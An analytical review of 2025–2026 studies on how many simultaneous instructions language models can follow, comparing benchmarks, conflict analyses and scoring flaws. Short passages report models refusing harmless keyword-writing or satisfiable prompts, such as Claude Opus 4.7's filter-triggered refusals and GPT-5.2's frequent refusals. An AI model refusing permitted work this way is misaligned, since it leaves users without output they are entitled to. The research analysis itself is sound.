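The compliance rates imply that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the models in the exponential group, included about 39 keywords out of 50, 43 out of 100, 42 out of 250 and 43 out of 500. Because the number barely changed, its rate roughly halved whenever the list doubled. It also took between 9 and 12 seconds per report at each of these sizes, which suggests that the reports hardly grew in length, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time rose from 17 seconds with ten keywords to 72 with 500. Report length may have limited some of the weaker models before their capacity to track instructions did, although time is only a rough guide to length.

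Reasoning models may have done less thinking at the highest instruction counts. At medium effort, o4-mini took 436 seconds with 250 keywords but only 29 seconds with 500, and the number of keywords it included fell from 217 to 172. It probably did far less intermediate thinking on the longer list. If so, reduced thinking explains part of the sharp drop after the threshold, and a different effort setting could shift that drop.

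The type of error also changed. Jaroslawicz and colleagues separate omissions, where the keyword is missing, from modifications, where the report contains a close variant. With 50 keywords, GPT-4o made about half as many omissions as modifications. With 100 it made four times as many omissions as modifications, and with 500 it made 14 times as many. Llama 4 Scout made 35 times as many with 500. A variant at least shows that the instruction had some effect on the text, and a user might well accept it. Someone reading the report without the keyword list would not notice an omission.

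### Position in the list

To test whether order matters, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divided the error rate in the last third of the keyword list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means the model missed later keywords more often. For most models the ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords and then fell to between 1.0 and 1.5. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, had a ratio of 3.4 with 100 keywords and 1.6 with 500.

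For the weakest models, the later fall in the ratio follows from their high miss rates, though the paper attributes it to models becoming overwhelmed and failing equally throughout the list. Llama 4 Scout missed 93.3% of the 500 keywords. Even if it had missed every keyword in the last two thirds of the list, it would still have missed 80% of those in the first third, and the ratio would have been only 1.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which missed far fewer, still had ratios of 1.8 and 1.7 at 500 keywords.

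The bias towards early keywords is also less universal than the paper claims. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4 missed a fifth of the keywords in lists of 250, and it missed later keywords half as often as earlier ones. There were about 250 misses over five runs, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other studies also differ on whether models follow early or late instructions more often. Purpura and colleagues gave models up to 20 instructions that a marketing department might use, such as keeping paragraphs short or supporting every claim. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early instructions more often, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed late ones more often. The method biases the results towards early positions, because position 3 occurs in almost every prompt, while position 20 occurs only in prompts with 20 instructions, where most models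 did worse anyway. The finding that some models followed late instructions more often is the more convincing one because it appeared despite this bias.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which models had to include 3 to 20 listed words. In that study, GPT-4 favoured words early in the list, while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Vasileva shuffled the order of instructions in prompts with up to 12 instructions and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed an instruction.

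*ConInstruct* (2025) found that when instructions conflict, models tend to follow the later one, though a person might also read the later one as a correction. When instructions are compatible, moving the important ones to the top of the prompt is risky unless the developer has tested it on the model in question.

### The 2026 rerun

The IFScale scores went out of date within a year. Arize reran the benchmark on newer models and described the rerun in a May 2026 blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, and the post ends by recommending it, but the company also published the code and data for the rerun.

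Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were within three points of the original with few instructions and differed by about ten points with 500. Arize attributes the ten-point difference to noise. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, whose five original runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, but less so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose standard deviation was under 3. Still, the curves had the same shape, and the difference is small compared with what Arize found next.

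The new models included all 500 keywords. Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words before it could find their limits:

| Model | Result with longer lists |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | About 99% up to 5,000 keywords, apart from one dip at 4,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very high up to 5,000, then often little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | First losses at about 750, nearly half missing at 2,000 |

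Some of the failures were of a new kind. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned a refusal with no report. Arize thinks that a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words like "anthrax" and "cyanide", which become more likely as the list grows. Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many requests. GPT-5.5 sometimes began a report, then stopped with a message that 4,000 exact terms could not fit into a coherent document. The objection is reasonable, because that many required words make it hard for a report to stay on a subject. But a developer would have to read to the end of the output to discover that it was incomplete.

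Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem above 5,000 keywords. It used up its output budget, the maximum length of its thinking and answer combined, before it had written much of the report. Running out of budget can make a model appear to handle fewer instructions than it actually can, even at much lower counts. When Vasileva raised the budget from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second among 15 models.

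The results at high instruction counts come from few runs. Arize made 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about 250 to each of the older models. It promised a formal paper, but neither that paper nor an independent rerun seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The improvement at 500 keywords is too large for these doubts to matter much, but the exact figures for prompts with thousands of keywords are less certain.

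### Mixed rules

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reported a far less encouraging result two months later. In its first experiment, each model had to write a short essay under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each remaining rule required or prohibited a particular word. A verifier checked all the rules.

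Eliav wrote each set of rules in four formats (Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols, plain text, flowing prose and a table) and put it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 20 trials for every combination, each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules. The all-satisfied rates, in percent, were:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
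| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Four essays written with 80 rules followed every rule, three from Gemini and one from Qwen 27B, although according to Eliav's abstract the rate of perfect compliance falls to zero for every model by that point. None of the 1,600 essays written with 120 or 160 rules followed them all.

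Even when no essay follows every instruction, the per-instruction rate can be high, as with the Aperica replies that each broke one rule. The essays may each miss a few different rules, or all miss the same one.

When the list is very long, scattered misses can produce a score of zero. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 keywords, so its average report was missing about 50, and it may never have written a complete one. That result is close to a perfect score in Arize's chart but would be close to zero on Eliav's measure.

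Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 93.8% of essays when given ten rules, but in none when given 80. If misses are independent, 93.8% corresponds to about 99.4% compliance per rule, and at that rate the model would have followed all 80 rules in about 60% of essays. Scattered misses at a constant rate therefore do not explain this drop. The added rules were also mostly simple ones about single words, so they should have been easier than the original five.

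There may be another explanation. Eliav reports in a footnote that repeating the analysis with only the five permanent rules gave the same floor by 80 instructions. Nearly every essay must therefore have broken at least one of those five, whether it was the same rule each time or different ones. Eliav doesn't give rates for individual rules, but the word range is a likely cause, because an essay that has to include dozens of particular words tends to get longer. If so, one rule caused nearly all the failures, as line length did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StyleMBPP, and the result doesn't show that models lose track of 80 rules. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt at around 40 instructions, but loosening a single rule might be enough.

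The effect of moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message varied by model. With 160 rules, the move raised the per-instruction compliance rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Format mattered less for most models. Results for Markdown and plain text were usually within about two points of each other, although Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini Flash, whose rate with 80 rules was 10.7 points lower for prose than for plain text, and 15 points lower for a table. Many of these replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. The format may have affected whether Gemini produced an answer much more than how well it followed the rules.

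### Whether keywords stand in for other instructions

Arize treats keywords as a proxy for instructions in general and concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files, though it concedes that its evidence is not proof. Jaroslawicz and colleagues are more cautious and warn that their results may not carry over to more complex instructions.

There are good reasons to be cautious about generalizing from keyword instructions to other kinds. A required word can go almost anywhere in a report, and nothing the model writes later can undo it. A paragraph count or word limit depends on the whole response, so each new sentence can break it. Keywords also rarely interfere with each other, except by making the text longer.

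In Vasileva's results, 15 models on average included required words in 98% of cases when that was the only instruction, and in 80% across all prompts with 1 to 12 instructions. By the same comparison, compliance fell from 100% to 40% for an exact number of paragraphs and from 100% to 54% for an exact number of sentences. All three instructions look about equally easy on a single-instruction benchmark. Only required words stay fairly easy when other instructions are added, so a test made entirely of them will overstate how many instructions a model can handle.

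Compliance also depends on when an instruction takes effect. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested models on prompts that combined a formatting instruction with another task. Compliance with bans on commas or certain words stayed at or near 100%, but one model's success at ending with a set phrase fell by 50%. Timing matters less for a required keyword, because the model can include it at any point in the response.

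GPT-5.5 appears in three of these tests, so they can be roughly compared. It included about 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test. In Vasileva's test of mixed instructions, many of them deliberately awkward, it followed every instruction in fewer than half of the prompts once they contained seven. The first score counts keywords individually, while the second counts only prompts where every instruction was followed. That difference can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.5 followed only 79.8% of individual instructions in Vasileva's test.

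The third test, from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), uses instructions closer to ordinary office work. A model drafts a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, with up to 80 instructions about content, language, wording and layout. In the outlined documents, each instruction applies to a single section, such as a requirement to write the history section in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these documents and scored above 0.9 even with the most instructions. Claude Fable 5, a newer model, averaged 0.88, and GPT-5 nano, a small model, averaged 0.59.

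Goldstein and colleagues also estimated the load effect directly by keeping the number of instructions in one section fixed and adding more to the rest of the document. With each step up in the number of instructions, the section's score fell by 0.4% to 1.5% for four leading models and by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Instructions about one part of a document therefore have little effect on how a strong model handles another part.

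GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 on tasks with instructions that apply to the whole document, although these tasks contained about a tenth as many instructions, and no model scored above 0.85. GPT-5 nano, a small model that is far behind GPT-5.5 elsewhere, also averaged 0.71. The tasks themselves may therefore be part of the problem, perhaps because some sets of instructions can't all be satisfied across a whole document. The judge model also adds some error, since it agreed only moderately with human raters (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Because the scores are weighted averages, they don't show how often a document met every instruction.

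The number of instructions is a poor measure of difficulty unless we also know how much of the response each one governs. Forty rules spread over ten sections may be easier for a current model to follow than eight that apply to every sentence. IFScale can't measure this difference, because each of its instructions requires only that one word appear somewhere in the report the model writes.

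## Whether instructions interfere with one another

Some instructions seem to interfere with one another, since eight rules that apply to every sentence can be harder to follow than forty spread over separate sections. When a response misses one of two instructions, the two may contradict each other, they may be hard to follow together, or the model may have made a mistake.

Some pairs of instructions contradict each other, so even a better model would fail to follow both. For example, if the whole response must be valid JSON, including a markdown header such as "## Reasoning" would make it invalid.

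Other pairs of instructions can be followed together, but awkwardly, because both shape the same text. Suppose a response must contain exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions" with at least two items. It can do both if two of the five bullets go in that section. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed each of these instructions when it was given alone but never followed both when they were given together. The model may have written five bullets of advice and then listed its assumptions as extra ones. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call awkward but compatible pairs soft conflicts and contradictory pairs hard conflicts.

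A model can also fail to follow an instruction when no other instruction interferes with it. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a text of random nouns and a list of rules such as "replace lake with stone". Each rule applied to a different word, so following one never made another harder to follow. The model made 95% of the required replacements with about 37 rules and did worse with more. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19 rules at the same 95% rate. So the number of rules doesn't fully determine the difficulty, even when the rules don't interfere with one another.

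Kutomanov argues that when compliance falls in tests based on essays or programs, the results can't show whether the model has reached its limit or the combined task is simply harder. Two studies from August 2026 nevertheless each favor one explanation. Anand and Chattaraj blame conflicts between particular pairs of instructions, while Vasileva blames accumulation, in which each instruction adds its own chance of failure.

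### Twenty instructions drawn at random

Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 instructions about format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content. They dropped two that needed a judge model, which left 22 with verifiers. They then drew random sets of 1 to 20 instructions, which they call stacks, with 30 stacks at each size, and added each stack to ten requests for advice.

The table shows the per-instruction rate in percent. The last two columns are upper limits calculated from the contradictions in the instruction list, as explained below.

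| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Highest possible per-instruction rate | Highest possible all-satisfied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 92 | 61 |
| 16 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 25.9 | 84 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 60.4 | 43.3 | 20.0 | 82 | 0 |

With one instruction, the three models perform equally well. With five, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead, but with twenty it follows only a third as many instructions as Sonnet. Someone who had tested the models with only one or five instructions would not have predicted that GPT-5-mini would fall behind Sonnet.

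The models' ranking also depends on the main task. When Anand and Chattaraj added the same instructions to school mathematics problems, the results with twenty instructions were almost the same as for advice. On HumanEval's coding problems, Sonnet followed 44.7% of twenty instructions, GPT-5-mini 44.3% and Gemini 34.4%. GPT-5-mini was far behind the other models on advice but nearly matched Sonnet on coding, so its 20% on advice can't be a general limit on how many instructions it can handle.

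GPT-5-mini may have scored that 20% by returning blank or truncated replies. A blank reply has no question marks, no "however", no capital letters and fewer than 50 words, and its first line is short, so it would pass four or five of the 22 instructions, or about a fifth. Compliance with three of those, the bans on question marks, "however" and capitals, also held up best as more instructions were added. This doesn't prove the explanation, but anyone rerunning the test should check for blank or truncated replies before concluding that the model ignored its instructions.

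### How much of the fall was unavoidable

Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept contradictory stacks, on the grounds that nobody screens real prompts. They list 15 impossible pairs of instructions. Nine combine valid JSON with something it rules out, such as markdown headers, bullet points or an opening "Answer:". Three combine all-lowercase text with a required label that starts with a capital. Two combine putting the whole reply in a code block with an instruction about how the reply starts or ends. The last combines a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150.

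These pairs are enough to calculate a ceiling. For a stack $S$ of $n$ instructions, let $d(S)$ be the smallest number that a response must break to avoid every impossible pair. The highest possible per-instruction rate is then

$$1-\frac{\text{average of } d(S)}{n}$$

For the full list of 22 instructions, $d$ is 4. Dropping JSON, the lowercase rule, the code block and one of the two length limits leaves 18 instructions, the most that are compatible, so no response can satisfy every instruction in a stack of 20. A random stack of 20 leaves out two of the 22, which sometimes removes a conflict, so $d$ averages about 3.5 and the ceiling is 82%.

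Sonnet fell 40 points short of a perfect score with twenty instructions, and at least 18 of those points were unattainable because some instructions were incompatible. GPT-5-mini fell 80 points short, so the same 18 points explain a much smaller share of its shortfall. More points may have been unattainable, because the calculation covers only pairs of instructions. For example, a 50-word limit might be compatible with each of five required sections separately but not with all five together.

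The ceiling also assumes that the model gives up the right instructions. A response that follows the instruction to use JSON has to break nearly every instruction that JSON rules out. This early structural choice lowers the ceiling at twenty instructions from 82% to about 55%.

Anand and Chattaraj illustrate this with a reply in which GPT-5-mini, given eight instructions, produced valid JSON but broke four others. They blame JSON for all four failures, but two were avoidable, so the model could have followed six instructions instead of four. JSON rules out the "Summary:" line and the "Assumptions" header. But it allows a first line of at most ten words, since a JSON object can open with a bracket on its own line, and it doesn't require capital letters. Their list of impossible pairs doesn't include JSON with either of these last two instructions.

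### What models do with impossible instructions

Models rarely point out that instructions contradict each other. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes 100 tasks about short videos, each with two or three requirements that can't all be met. One task is to mention the visible ingredients in a cooking video while using nouns only for people and utensils. Ten models pointed out a conflict in only 60 of 1,000 total responses. Most of the clear and relevant responses simply followed a convenient part of the request.

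Vasileva tested text models on 444 impossible prompts and found regular preferences. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models included the words in at least 73% of cases and kept to the ban in at most 7%. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers written as digits, models usually followed the ban. In the video tests, models followed the requirement over the prohibition in 23 of the 25 cases that showed a clear preference, but the result for digits shows that this isn't a general rule.

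A longer prompt doesn't seem to make this behaviour consistently worse. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed one conflict among either two or twelve instructions and measured how often the reply chose one of the conflicting options. Replies did so 10 points more often with twelve instructions than with two for Qwen 3 models, 18 points less often for Qwen 3.5, and about equally often for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Only the Qwen 3.5 difference was clearly more than noise.

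### Conflicts between pairs

To find which instructions interfere, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs that the 22 instructions can form. For instructions $A$ and $B$, they calculated

$$\text{interaction}=P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A)\,P(B)$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the rates for each instruction alone, and $P(A\text{ and }B)$ is the rate at which responses follow both when the prompt contains both. A value near zero means that the pair does as well as independent failures would predict. The five bullets and the "Assumptions" section score −1, the worst possible value.

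Sonnet had significant conflicts in 41 pairs, including the 15 that are impossible to satisfy. That leaves 26 of the 216 satisfiable pairs, or 12%. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% for this share, which excludes 12%, so either at least one of the figures is wrong or the interval describes something else. A standard interval for 26 out of 216 would run from about 8% to 17%. Before the experiment, Anand and Chattaraj predicted that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, and the result reaches that only if the impossible pairs are counted.

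JSON was the main source of conflict for all three models, and it conflicted even with instructions that can be followed in JSON. Sonnet followed both JSON and an instruction to include three numbered citations in only 10% of responses, although a JSON text field can hold citations. Asking for at least two named sources often formed helpful pairs with instructions that required a section, perhaps because the section gave the model somewhere to put the sources. Sonnet had 42 significant helpful pairs and 41 conflicts.

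Models agree only weakly on which instructions conflict, although Anand and Chattaraj describe the pattern as reproducible. The correlation between any two models' interactions is between 0.23 and 0.28, even with the 15 pairs that nearly every model must fail included. A list of problem pairs from one model is therefore a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems for another.

Their data also count against pairwise conflict as the main cause of the decline. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts (36, compared with 48 for Gemini) but declined the most as instructions were added. They acknowledge in an appendix that its decline comes from accumulation, although their conclusion attributes the decline to pairwise conflicts.

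### Rewriting the prompt

Anand and Chattaraj then tried to recover some of the loss by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each stack once. The rewriter grouped related instructions, merged overlapping ones, added a note on which instruction to prefer if two conflicted, and ended the prompt with a reminder to check every item. A developer can reuse the rewritten prompt for every query, so the extra cost is small.

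The rewrite helped weaker models most. In stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, it raised the per-instruction rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini Flash. Sonnet's rate fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. In a smaller test of nine models with 20 instructions, Claude Haiku gained 9 points and GPT-5.5 gained 4, while Claude Opus and Gemini Pro each lost a point or two.

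Anand and Chattaraj attribute the improvement to the rewriting itself, because two simpler changes did little for GPT-5-mini. With twenty instructions, its rate was 20.4% for the original prompt, 21.2% with padding of the same length, 21.4% with the instructions reordered and 32.2% with the full rewrite. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, because the rewrite raised its rate by 5.0 points and padding alone raised it by 2.9. For Sonnet, padding and reordering each lowered the rate by more than 12 points, so prompt layout can affect even a strong model.

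Some of the gain may come from choosing which instructions to drop so that the model can follow more of the others. If the rewriter adds an instruction to drop JSON when it conflicts with other instructions, the model can follow up to nine more. The per-instruction rate goes up, but a developer whose software needs JSON is worse off. Anand and Chattaraj also didn't compare the rewrite with a prompt that a competent person had organised by hand.

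### Compatible instructions

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, avoids most contradictions between instructions. It has 36 types of instruction, all with verifiers, and combines 1 to 12 of them in a request for a short text. A program rejects incompatible sets before they reach any model. For example, a response can't have three paragraphs of at least two sentences each if it must also have exactly five sentences, beginning with the letters of DREAM, because the paragraphs need at least six. The program rejected about 32% of candidate sets of four instructions and 98% of sets of twelve.

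The screening may still have let some impossible sets through. The published list of blocked pairs omits at least two impossible ones: stating the word count as a numeral while using no digits, and starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one while repeating no words. Vasileva uses the second pair elsewhere as an example of an impossible prompt. The list seems to date from an earlier version with 30 types, so the final program may have blocked both pairs. If it didn't, the scores for larger sets are slightly too low.

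Even with this screening, all 15 models declined sharply as instructions were added. GPT-5.5, the best of them, followed 98.4% of instructions given alone, 83.8% in sets of seven and 53.0% in sets of twelve. Its all-satisfied rate dropped below 50% at seven instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

Compliance fell much faster for some types of instruction than for others. The table compares each type's average compliance rate across all models when the instruction was given alone with its average across all prompts of 1 to 12 instructions.

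| Instruction | Alone | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include an exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| End every sentence with a different word | 99% | 59% |
| Make the first letters of the sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Put the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

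Compliance with instructions about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with instructions about words. Vasileva found that the fastest declines were often for instructions that models nearly followed, for example by writing 48 words when the prompt asked for 50. These instructions require the model to keep count or keep checking throughout the response, whereas avoiding one word requires no counting. The relationship is only moderate (a correlation of −0.58), and there are exceptions. A ban on a letter is easy to break with a single slip, but models still followed it well in larger sets of instructions.

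### Uncorrelated failures can still involve interference

Vasileva's case for accumulation rests on the weak correlation between failures. For each pair of instructions, Vasileva calculated the phi coefficient, which is 1 if a model always follows both or misses both, 0 if the outcomes are unrelated, and −1 if it always follows exactly one. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067, and more than half were within 0.05 of zero. The highest values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an exact sentence count and a rule that the sentences' first letters spell a given word.

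Vasileva concludes that instructions don't interfere in pairs and that no choice of instructions can reduce the decline. A low phi doesn't establish this, because it compares only responses to prompts that already contain both instructions. Suppose a model always follows $A$ and $B$ when each appears alone, but when they appear together, it follows each in half of its responses, independently of the other. Phi is zero, although each instruction has halved the other's rate. Anand and Chattaraj's measure would give −0.75, because it compares the rate of following both instructions with the rates for each alone.

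The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Vasileva shows that misses don't cluster much within a response, but not why each instruction becomes harder to follow in a larger set. Across all models, the share of individual instructions followed fell from 71% with one instruction to 29% with twelve. If the only cause were that more instructions give more chances to miss one, that share would have stayed at 71% while the share of responses satisfying every instruction fell.

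For GPT-5.5, the load effect lowers compliance more than accumulation does. If the model followed each of seven instructions independently at its single-instruction rate of 98.4%, 89% of responses would comply fully, but under half did. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the model losing track of instructions from the difficulty of writing one text under seven rules. Its results also don't imply that every set of seven instructions is equally hard. A prompt with seven forbidden words would be far easier to follow than one with seven rules about sentence order.

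Elder and colleagues measure interference differently, but their measure has an arithmetical flaw. They gave several open models up to ten compatible instructions. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. They attribute part of this fall to growing conflict between instructions. To measure conflict, they ran every pair of instructions separately, counted the responses that missed at least one of the two, added the results for all pairs and divided by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

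The score would rise this way even if the average pair of instructions conflicted no more in larger sets. A set of $n$ instructions has $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so dividing their total by $n$ gives a score proportional to $n-1$. Dividing the published scores by $n-1$ gives 0.24, 0.22, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.23 for two, four, six, eight and ten instructions, so the average pair was no more difficult in the larger sets. Independent misses would also produce this value. If a model follows each of two instructions 88% of the time, it misses at least one in 23% of responses. The score therefore can't explain why compliance fell.

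*VCIFBench* provides some evidence that adding instructions to a prompt reduces compliance with certain instructions more than others. Across its ten models, compliance with instructions to write an exact number of sentences was 90% in prompts with at most three instructions and 70% in prompts with six or more. Compliance fell from 87.5% to 60% for instructions to end with a prescribed phrase, but rose from 35% to 53% for instructions to leave out specified content. The prompts also differed in their main tasks, so some of these changes may not be due to the added instructions.

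### Averages and lost answers

Vasileva's figures also show why multiplying a rate averaged over many models is unsafe. In sets of eight instructions, the 15 models followed 40.7% on average. Raising that to the eighth power predicts that all eight would be followed about 0.08% of the time, but the observed rate was 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high.

Differences between models can explain most of the mismatch, without any special ability to combine instructions. GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of instructions in sets of eight, which by itself predicts that it would satisfy all eight 17% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 12.1% and would almost never satisfy all eight. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives 1.5%. The remaining gap probably comes from differences between prompts, since a model can complete an easy set of eight far more often than its average rate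 suggests.

Small correlations also matter here, because failures that look nearly independent in pairs can depart noticeably from independence in sets of eight. If a language model follows 40.7% of instructions and every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.067, its chance of following all eight instructions is about 0.5% under the beta-binomial model, six times the chance if outcomes were independent.

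Vasileva reports that models beat the independence prediction by 26 points even with a single instruction. This can't be a real effect, because with one instruction the observed and predicted rates are the same and the difference must be zero. The prediction seems to use each instruction's average rate across prompts with different numbers of instructions, which is lower than its rate when given alone. The apparent benefit of small sets therefore isn't evidence of how models combine instructions.

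DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% on both the per-instruction and the all-satisfied rate. Taken at face value, this would mean that its responses usually followed either every instruction or none. Vasileva attributes the result to how the scoring program extracted answers. The program looked for the final answer between two tags, and when it found none, it scored the whole output, including the model's intermediate thinking. DeepSeek used the tags in only 73% of responses and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. A single formatting error could therefore make a response fail nearly all its instructions at once.

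The exact match may also be partly a coincidence of weighting. Like IFEval's score, this per-instruction rate pools individual checks, so prompts with more instructions count for more, while the all-satisfied rate counts every prompt once. DeepSeek did far better on prompts with few instructions, which raises the second rate relative to the first. Lost answers are still a serious problem. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek a larger output budget in a separate test, it first fell below 50% at five instructions instead of three.

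Several changes in the rankings are hard to interpret for this reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second with one instruction, but over all prompts it came eleventh on the per-instruction rate and third on the all-satisfied rate. DeepSeek's corresponding ranks were third, fourteenth and seventh. Missing tags may explain much of the movement for both models. Llama 3.1 405B always used the tags and still fell from sixth on the per-instruction rate to twelfth on the all-satisfied rate, but only four points separate tenth place from fourteenth on the all-satisfied rate. The clearest result is that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 took the top two places on both rates, although Opus was fifth with one instruction.

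Models also failed some prompts by refusing them, which had little to do with any particular instruction. Refusals made up about half of the failures on satisfiable prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5, and under 1% for the Llama models. A refusal usually misses most of the instructions at once, so a low score may show that a model declined the task too readily rather than that it lost track of the instructions.

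### Why published limits range from six instructions to thousands

By August 2026, a developer could find evidence that the best models cope with about six instructions and evidence that they cope with 5,000. The main results are:

| Study | Model | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | GPT-5.5 | Mixed, screened for conflicts | Under half of responses follow all seven |
| Anand and Chattaraj | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mixed, unscreened | 60% of twenty followed |
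| Kutomanov | GPT-4o mini | Separate word replacements | 95% of replacements correct with about 37 rules |
| Eliav | Five models | Word rules and five rules on form | Almost no essay follows all 80 |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Required keywords | 69% of 500 included |
| Arize | GPT-5.5 | Required keywords | About 99% of 5,000 included |

The type of instruction accounts for most of the range. GPT-5.5 appears at both extremes even when both results are measured by the all-satisfied rate. Its limit is above 500 for keywords, since it included every keyword in lists of 500, but below seven for Vasileva's mixed instructions.

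Vasileva also aimed for instructions that pilot models would follow 20% to 80% of the time when given alone, so that the test would separate strong models from weak ones. By contrast, Harada and colleagues removed instructions that models rarely followed alone. A limit stated as a number of instructions therefore depends partly on which instructions the researchers chose.

The choice of rate matters most for long lists, where a model can include 99% of the keywords without writing a single complete report. Kutomanov's limit of about 37 rules allows 5% of replacements to be wrong. If a text needs 100 replacements and errors are independent, fewer than 1% of the answers at that limit will be entirely correct.

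The two keyword results are about a year apart, and they differ because the models tested belong to different generations. Kutomanov's figure is for a small model from July 2024, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Satisfiability affects Anand and Chattaraj's results most. About 61% of their possible five-instruction stacks contain no pair of instructions that are impossible to follow together, and the share drops to 30% at eight instructions and 7% at twelve. A flawless model's all-satisfied rate would fall below 50% by eight instructions.

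## How added instructions and the main task affect each other

These limits describe only how well models follow the added instructions, not whether they also get the main task right. Tests that ask for essays and reports would rarely reveal failure at the main task, because almost any passable text counts as success. Even IFScale, which replaced incoherent reports with new ones, doesn't show how often the keywords spoiled a report.

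Added instructions and the main task can interfere with each other. Added instructions can lower accuracy on the main task. If they do, a mathematics score from a test without them overstates accuracy on a prompt that also requires JSON and a 100-word limit. A hard main task can also make a model fail to follow instructions that it would otherwise follow. IFEval's main tasks are mostly easy writing tasks, so its scores may overstate how reliably models follow instructions during harder tasks.

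### IFEval instructions with a second task

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Avni Mittal took 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 instruction types, and measured how often three models followed the instruction. Mittal then appended a second task to the same prompts: a trivia question, an MMLU question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five school arithmetic problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The table shows how often the models still followed the instruction, in percent:

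| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| MMLU question | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News summary | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

The drops range from 1.1 to 19.5 points, although the abstract gives 2% to 21%. They don't closely follow the difficulty of the added task, since DeepSeek did better with three arithmetic problems than with one. The figures for five problems are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80% for o4-mini.

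Compliance fell most for instructions due at the end of a response and least for prohibitions. Mittal compares this pattern to how people remember things they have to do later. A prohibition applies at every word, but the model has to add a closing phrase only after writing hundreds of words about something else.

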